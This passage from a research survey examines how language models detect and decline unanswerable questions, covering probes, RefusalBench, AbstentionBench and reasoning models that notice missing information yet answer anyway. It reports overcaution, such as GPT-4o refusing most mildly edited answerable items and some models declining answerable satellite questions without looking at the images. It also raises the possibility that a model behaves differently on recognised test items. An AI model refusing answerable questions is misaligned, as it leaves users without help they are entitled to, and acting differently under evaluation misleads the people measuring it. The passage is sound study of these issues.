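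Transfer between the mathematics sets and SQuAD 2.0 also depended on the choice of layer. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at one layer, but from 0.38 to 0.94 at the layer that seemed best after two more datasets were added. Kamiński and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether models represent the different grounds separately.

Slobodkin and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that their probes transferred between SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. They argued that the probes found something more abstract than shallow features, because the transferred probes still did much better than probes trained on the first layer. But that baseline was very weak, because it used the first layer's representation of the first word of the response, which contains no information about the words of the question. A bag-of-words classifier would have been a better comparison.

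Their other experiment gives better evidence that the model uses this information. They erased the direction that separated the two classes in Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model. Its F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while the share of answerable questions that it got exactly right fell only from 87.1% to 82.0%.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* compares trained classifiers with mean-difference directions. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2 points for the classifiers and 7.4 for the directions. These figures ignore false alarms, so they don't establish that the classifiers had learned many more artifacts. In Llama-3-8B, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 detected 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable items, but its F1 averaged over both classes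 was only 48.6, so it must have misclassified most of the answerable items. Resetting the threshold on MuSiQue raised this F1 to 77.0 without changing the direction.

With reset thresholds, the directions from the reading datasets had F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. The label in the reading datasets depends on what the passage contains, so these directions are unlikely to reflect SelfAware's contrast between trivia and philosophy. The SelfAware result is therefore more informative than a higher score from a probe trained on SelfAware.

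Shi and colleagues found a similar effect of training. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. When SUM's unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, it refused 94%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 90% to 88%, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. But Shi and colleagues didn't report refusals on answerable factual questions, and the model could have refused those too.

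### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to generate new tests instead of relying on a fixed one. It starts with questions that a passage answers and applies one of 176 types of edit to the question, the passage or both. The edits introduce ambiguity, contradictions, gaps in information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, or requests for opinions that the passage can't support.

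In one original item, the question is when the East India Company took control of India. The edited version refers only to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, which makes the question ambiguous.

Each type of edit in the benchmark has a mild, a medium and a severe form. A mild edit introduces something that looks like a defect but leaves the question answerable, while medium and severe edits make it unanswerable. A model that refuses whenever a passage looks defective will therefore do badly on the mild edits.

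Four language models generated the edits, and an edit entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. One version has 1,600 items based on 100 questions from Natural Questions. The other has 1,506 items based on 100 questions from GaRAGe, each with ten passages. A human expert checked 180 items from each version and accepted 93.1% of the Natural Questions items and 88.3% of the GaRAGe items.

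The table gives results on the Natural Questions version, in percent.

| Model | Mild edit: answered correctly | Mild edit: refused | Stronger edit: answered anyway | Stronger edit: refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 71.0 | 17.8 | 21.5 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 32.2 | 10.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5 | 36.7 | 10.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 62.8 | 4.3 | 51.8 |

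Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at refusing for the right reason, with 73.0%. On the GaRAGe version, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 47.4%. All of these models are well behind current ones.

The mild edits provide the most useful evidence about cues. Muhamed and colleagues chose only original questions that all their leading models had answered correctly, so each model started at 100% accuracy. After edits that shouldn't have changed the answer, even o4-mini's accuracy fell to 71.0%. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the edited questions, which suggests that it often responded to signs of a problem without checking whether the problem mattered. Some mild edits may have made questions harder than intended, but that is unlikely to explain so many refusals.

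A refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the expected reason, so the scores partly measure how well models identify that reason. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, models on average gave the expected reason 7.6% of the time, said that information was missing 81.9% of the time, and answered the question 5.7% of the time. If someone asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries, "information is missing" seems like a good reason to refuse.

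### Does fresh data remove artifacts?

Muhamed and colleagues justify generating new tests by saying that models exploit artifacts of fixed benchmarks. They support the claim with an argument, a citation to earlier work and a theorem. Their main experiments don't compare scores on an old test set with scores on a fresh one, so they don't measure how much models do this.

The theorem concerns the error in a benchmark score. Let ε be the largest error one is willing to accept, n the number of test items, and Δ the amount by which the score that the old test was built to measure has drifted from the one that matters now. For a fixed test, the probability of a larger error is at most

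2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

as long as Δ is smaller than ε. For a fresh test in a single round, Δ disappears. With 1,600 items and an acceptable error of 5 points, the limit is about 0.07% for the fresh test. If the drift is 3 points, the limit for the fixed test is 56%.

The theorem is mathematically sound, but it assumes Δ. It shows what would happen if models had adapted to a fixed test, without showing that they have. It also requires independent items, but RefusalBench's 1,600 items come from only 100 questions.

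A bigger problem is that fresh items can contain the same artifacts of the generator, so they protect much less well against these than against memorized answers. If an ambiguity edit usually adds a sentence about a second company, new examples will usually have it too, and a larger sample will only measure the model's response to it more precisely. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that models could overfit to the patterns of their edits, but reply that a model would still have to generalize to new questions and passages. A model that relies on a surface cue can do this, because the cue works on any item with the same pattern.

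### Traces, wrong labels and narrow tests

Automatic edits often leave traces. Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2018 that systems handled rule-based edits far better than questions written by people. Shi and colleagues let o3-mini decline to edit a problem because they worried about results such as a clock showing "25:15". In UNK-VQA, annotators judged whether each question was still answerable after the edit. Of 5,000 unanswerable examples, 34.9% were labeled that way because they were hard to understand, so a system could reject many of these without checking the image.

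Deleting information leaves a simpler cue, since the unanswerable version is shorter. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes linguistics puzzles unsolvable by removing one example from each, and pairs each altered puzzle with its solvable original. Removing an unnecessary example from other puzzles would provide a control, because those puzzles would also be shorter but still solvable.

An edit meant to make a question unanswerable can also leave it answerable. Two of SUM's creators reviewed 300 edits from each of two models and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's and 66.78% of GPT-4o's to be correct. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which reflects how hard it is to tell whether an olympiad problem has become unsolvable.

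Suppose that a share e of the items labelled unanswerable are really answerable. A perfect detector will rank those items no higher than the other answerable ones, so its measured AUROC will be

1 − e/2

With e at 13%, this is about 0.93. A probe that scored higher on such data would be at least partly detecting the edit itself. The largest gap between a probe and TF-IDF in Kamiński and colleagues' results was 0.72. If that gap occurred on SUM, the probe scored 0.96. This is only a reason for suspicion, because their sample may have contained fewer errors. Shi and colleagues checked the 246 problems in their own test set by hand.

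Sometimes the original question was already doubtful. A church in a county near Wenzhou doesn't establish that Ye Rongguang was born in that county. The passage for the East India Company question says the company gained a foothold in India in 1611, which isn't the same as taking control. By SQuAD 2.0's standards, that question might count as unanswerable before any edit. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports that 26 of 100 apparent errors by its method were errors in the labels of SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions.

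Generating problems from scratch makes the labels more reliable. Ouyang's *TreeCut* represents each mathematics problem as a tree of conditions and removes one that the answer depends on, which makes the problem unsolvable by construction. In their worst cases, GPT-4o invented answers to 64% of these problems and o3-mini to 44%. However, the problems all follow the same few patterns.

Matched pairs also test only what a small edit can change. A model could do well on SUM by checking that every quantity in a problem has a value. That check is useful, but it wouldn't help with "Did we invent math or discover it?" *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable mathematics problems but fail to abstain. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to questions that nobody can answer.

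Some of those questions do have nearly identical versions that can be answered. "How many people lived in London in 1801?" has an answer because Britain held its first census that year, while nobody knows the figure for 801. The two questions differ by one digit, and treating them differently requires some knowledge of historical records. It is much harder to think of a small edit that would give the question about inventing mathematics an agreed answer.

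## AbstentionBench: whether models act on the cues

A classifier that only counts words can identify most of KUQ's unanswerable questions, yet language models trained on much of the internet still answer many similar questions. The classifier has an advantage because it was trained on hundreds of labelled questions and could learn that "will" usually signals an unanswerable one. A chatbot gets a single question with no label, and often no instruction that it may decline. The word "will" can raise the chatbot's score only if the word already makes it more likely to decline.

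Text-only baselines can't measure that reaction. Measuring it requires responses from models that weren't trained on the questions, which AbstentionBench provides for 20 models.

### What AbstentionBench measures

Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, FalseQA, (QA)², UMWP and most of KUQ. They left out SelfAware because its questions have no category labels, and expected it to give similar results to KUQ. They also left out Natural Questions because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries can be answered even without the passage.

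A response counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, asks for clarification, corrects a false premise or gives clear caveats. Llama 3.1 8B judges the responses, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. It missed 17% of the responses that the annotators had labeled as abstentions, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The judge's prompt also contains the correct label for the question, with a warning that it may be unreliable. A judge that relies on the label will tend to count a vague reply as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when it is answerable. That would make every model look better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

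The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that refused every question would get perfect recall, just as it would score perfectly on the one-sided refusal rates on SelfAware. But on most datasets nearly all abstentions were on unanswerable questions, so the models rarely refused questions they should have answered.

### Scores with strong and weak cues

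Average recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, and model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. The paper breaks down the smaller model's results by category. The table shows these results next to the TF-IDF scores of Kamiński and colleagues where they tested a dataset from the same category.

| Category | Datasets discussed earlier | TF-IDF (AUROC) | Recall |
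|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | None | – | 95% |
| Unclear intent | KUQ (ambiguous) | – | 82% |
| Answer unknown | KUQ (future, unsolved) | 0.94 | 79% |
| Subjective | KUQ (controversial) | 0.94 | 73% |
| Missing context | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, UMWP | At most 0.56 | 69% |
| False premise | FalseQA, (QA)², KUQ (false assumption) | – | 53% |

Recall is only 4 to 10 points higher where the cues are stronger, while TF-IDF goes from near chance to almost perfect. If Llama relied mainly on vocabulary, the gap in recall should be much larger. The comparison is rough because each category also includes other datasets, some with strong cues.

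Those other datasets provide a clearer test. MediQ is a set of medical questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues made its unanswerable versions by deleting everything about the patient. The unanswerable version is therefore always shorter, so a classifier that measured only length should separate the two almost perfectly. Yet models did not use this cue, and the lowest recall on MediQ was nearly zero.

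Results also varied widely across three other datasets with the same kind of deletion. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the shortened school mathematics problems in GSM8K-Abstain, 70% of those from MMLU's mathematics exams and 53% of the science questions in GPQA-Abstain. The last two datasets are multiple-choice, so the answer options may have led the model to guess. One shortened science question reads "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" and offers four pairs of places in a cell. Another model, s1.1, chose "ribosome to the proteasome".

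Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three newer commercial models on parts of AbstentionBench. These are the percentages of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns (nobody knows) | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| KUQ, controversial | 86 | 93 | 100 |
| BBQ (missing context) | 100 | 84 | 96 |
| UMWP (missing context) | 62 | 68 | 62 |
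| (QA)² (false premise) | 56 | 59 | 67 |
| FreshQA (stale) | 73 | 36 | 20 |

All three models did better on KUQ's controversial questions, where cues are strong, than on UMWP, where TF-IDF found almost none. This gap is larger than Llama's, and cues may explain it. But chatbots may also have been trained to hedge on controversial subjects, and missing quantities may be harder to notice. The samples are also small. Judging from the percentages, each dataset had between 14 and 56 unanswerable questions, which gives the UMWP scores a margin of error of about 13 points.

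The low FreshQA scores may not be failures. AbstentionBench labels a FreshQA question unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out about a year later, and their training data may include the new answers.

### The same questions after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the chat models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points (20 for the first pair and 28 for the second). In relative terms, the reasoning models abstained about 30% and 39% less often.

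Both models in each pair were given the same questions, with the same cues, so differences in the cues can't explain the drop. Training changed how the models responded. It may have made them less likely to react to a cue, or less likely to decline after finding a real defect.

Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered average recall by only one or two points.

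Later work mostly supports the finding. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and chat versions of models from six families. The chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot along with an image of the scene. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 made it abstain less often.

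### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

One example from s1.1 shows how a model can notice a problem and still answer. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. If the ladder has length L and its foot is a distance x from the wall, the height y satisfies x² + y² = L². Differentiating gives

dy/dt = −(x/y) × dx/dt = −(√(L² − 9)/3) × dx/dt

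when y is 3. The answer depends on the length of the ladder and the speed of its foot, and the question gives neither. The model's reasoning mentions both gaps. It then tries ladders of several lengths, works backwards from the multiple-choice options and answers 6√2 metres per second.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* studies this systematically in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They still abstained on only 17% to 54% of SUM's unanswerable problems and 31% to 82% of UMWP's.

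Many of the failures were responses that never reached an answer. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 17% of the SUM problems and invented an answer to 28%. On the other 55%, it ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, often while repeating that something seemed to be missing.

To check whether the models had recognised the flaw, the researchers interrupted their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the responses that never finished, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. The researchers also asked the interrupted models why the problem was unanswerable, and many gave a correct explanation. This second test is weaker because the question reveals that the problem has no answer.

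They also trained probes on activations from the models' reasoning, and for most models the probes' accuracy passed 80% by the end of the reasoning. The probes were trained on some SUM problems and tested on others, so they may have detected traces of the edits. The model may also have written by then that a value is missing, which a text classifier could detect just as well.

The models' explanations for their own abstentions are more informative. On SUM, between 85% and 92% of abstentions included a correct reason. A model that abstained only because a problem looked odd would struggle to name the missing fact so often, so these abstentions probably depend on more than a surface cue.

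Tsvilodub and colleagues found that on unanswerable questions, reasoning models first mention missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. But this doesn't always mean that the model has recognised a defect in the question. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but answerable questions also made up a larger share of all the abstentions it counted. The models also express doubt about sound questions. This is especially true of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and check itself.

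Newer work still finds a gap between detecting a problem and abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning raised both detection and abstention rates, but the abstention rate stayed lower. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a paper on tax questions, addresses this gap with a second model call that only looks for contradictions and can overrule the answer. With this check, the system abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory questions, and accuracy on sound questions fell by at most 5.1 points.

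### What one line of instruction changes

Kamiński and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. They scored a model as correct if it refused an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one.

| | Qwen3.5 | Granite | Gemma 4 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
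| No instruction | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| One-line instruction to abstain | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Probe decides when to abstain | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The instruction added 23 to 27 points without any training, so the models had information they weren't using by default. The gain looks less impressive beside a program that refuses every question, which would score 0.50 on this set. All four models scored below that without the instruction and 8 to 16 points above it with the instruction.

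The probe did worse than the instruction because its threshold suited some datasets and not others. On Qwen and Granite, it classified 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems as unanswerable, but none of the SQuAD questions. It still ranked questions better than chance within nearly every dataset, so a detector, like a model, can contain useful information and still make poor decisions.

These pooled scores don't show what information models used once they had the instruction. The gain should be concentrated in SelfAware if the instruction mainly let models react to style, but should extend to SUM and SQuAD 2.0 if it led them to check for missing facts. There is reason for caution, because a similar instruction in Wagner's premise-challenge experiment made models challenge many sound questions too.

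An instruction can even supply the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall with a longer system prompt, and precision hardly fell. But the prompt describes much of what the benchmark tests, including unclear questions, false assumptions and requests for personal opinions. A model told that it can't give personal opinions only has to recognise a request for one to get the question right.

### Trained detectors and untrained models

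Cues most directly inflate the scores of detectors trained on labelled examples, such as word classifiers, probes and fine-tuned models, because training favours any feature that separates the labels. A model that hasn't been trained on such examples hasn't learned which cues predict the label, so a predictive cue doesn't by itself raise its score.

Suppose that a share c of the unanswerable questions contain a cue. A model abstains on a share r₁ of the questions with the cue and a share r₀ of those without it. Its recall is

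recall = r₀ + c(r₁ − r₀)

If the two groups are otherwise alike, the cue contributes c(r₁ − r₀) to recall. For example, if c is 80%, r₁ is 85% and r₀ is 60%, recall is 80%, and the cue accounts for 20 points of that. If r₁ equals r₀, the cue contributes nothing, even if it predicts the label perfectly.

"Untrained" here means only that the model did not train on the benchmark's labels. Developers teach chat models to be careful with opinions and predictions, which raises r₁ for the kinds of question that fill SelfAware and KUQ. A more direct way to measure the model's reaction to the cue would be to rewrite a question to remove the cue while keeping its label, as with the question about transport in 2050.

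Some recent models seem to decline to answer based on the question alone. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land, and "insufficient evidence" is always an allowed answer. That answer was correct for 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models each chose it in at least 30 of their 36 attempts.

But three of OpenAI's models also often abstained on answerable questions. In one group of these, GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in 30% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 39% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%. In most of those cases they hadn't opened an image, so they can't have based the decision on what it showed. They may have judged from experience that satellite images wouldn't settle the question, but Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered between a third and just over half of the questions that each model always declined.

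### When the benchmark becomes the training target

Tülu 3 is an early example of a model whose developers trained it on a benchmark's questions. Its training data includes questions from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. AbstentionBench contains other CoCoNot questions, which fall into every category except missing context. In the 8-billion-parameter version, training raised recall in most categories but lowered it for missing context.

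One would expect this if the model had learned the kinds of question it trained on. But Kirichenko and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was trained differently, so CoCoNot may not be the cause. They also warn that scores may rise as developers reuse the public questions and models adapt to quirks in those questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, a set of mathematics problems with one value removed. Their reward penalised any reasoning that continued after the model had noticed missing information. On other questions from the same two benchmarks, recall rose by an average of 17.5 points and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3. The small loss in accuracy shows that the models were not refusing every question, but the test questions came from the same sources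 as the training questions and were edited in the same ways. It is therefore unclear whether the models learned to spot missing information or to recognise what unanswerable questions look like in these datasets.

Testing on a different dataset doesn't always rule out the effect of surface cues. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses 300 questions from CoCoNot, SelfAware and KUQ to find the training examples that most affect abstention, then measures abstention on AbstentionBench. Since AbstentionBench contains CoCoNot and KUQ, a change in how a model reacts to the style of those datasets' questions would look like a general change in abstention.

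Some direct evidence suggests that training models to abstain can teach them the wrong thing. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained a model to refuse when it received a randomly chosen wrong document. The model still gave unsupported answers 66.58% of the time, because it had learned a general habit of refusing rather than how to tell whether the document supported an answer. *Solving versus Verifying* also cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which a model learned to abstain through reinforcement learning but did so poorly on unfamiliar questions.

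Cues matter less in some other training methods. Pan and colleagues trained models on 656 questions that all had answers, and rewarded abstention more when the model's own attempts kept failing. The reward for abstaining therefore depended on what the model could do, though subject and difficulty could still serve as cues. *Abstain-R1* rewarded its model for correctly explaining what was missing as well as for refusing, and a model can't earn the explanation reward just by recognizing the word "will".

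A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark might also recognise the style of a test question and abstain more often than it would with a real user. None of these experiments tests for that. Many of their prompts include a warning that the question may have no answer, and *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* found that merely offering an "Unknown" option makes models decline questions they could answer. It attributes this mainly to supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate sample responses.

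A direct test would put the same request in two settings. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Researchers could present this question once as a numbered test item and once during an ordinary conversation about the dog, then repeat both with the weight included. If the model asked for the missing weight only in the test item, its benchmark score would overstate how often it asks pet owners for missing information.
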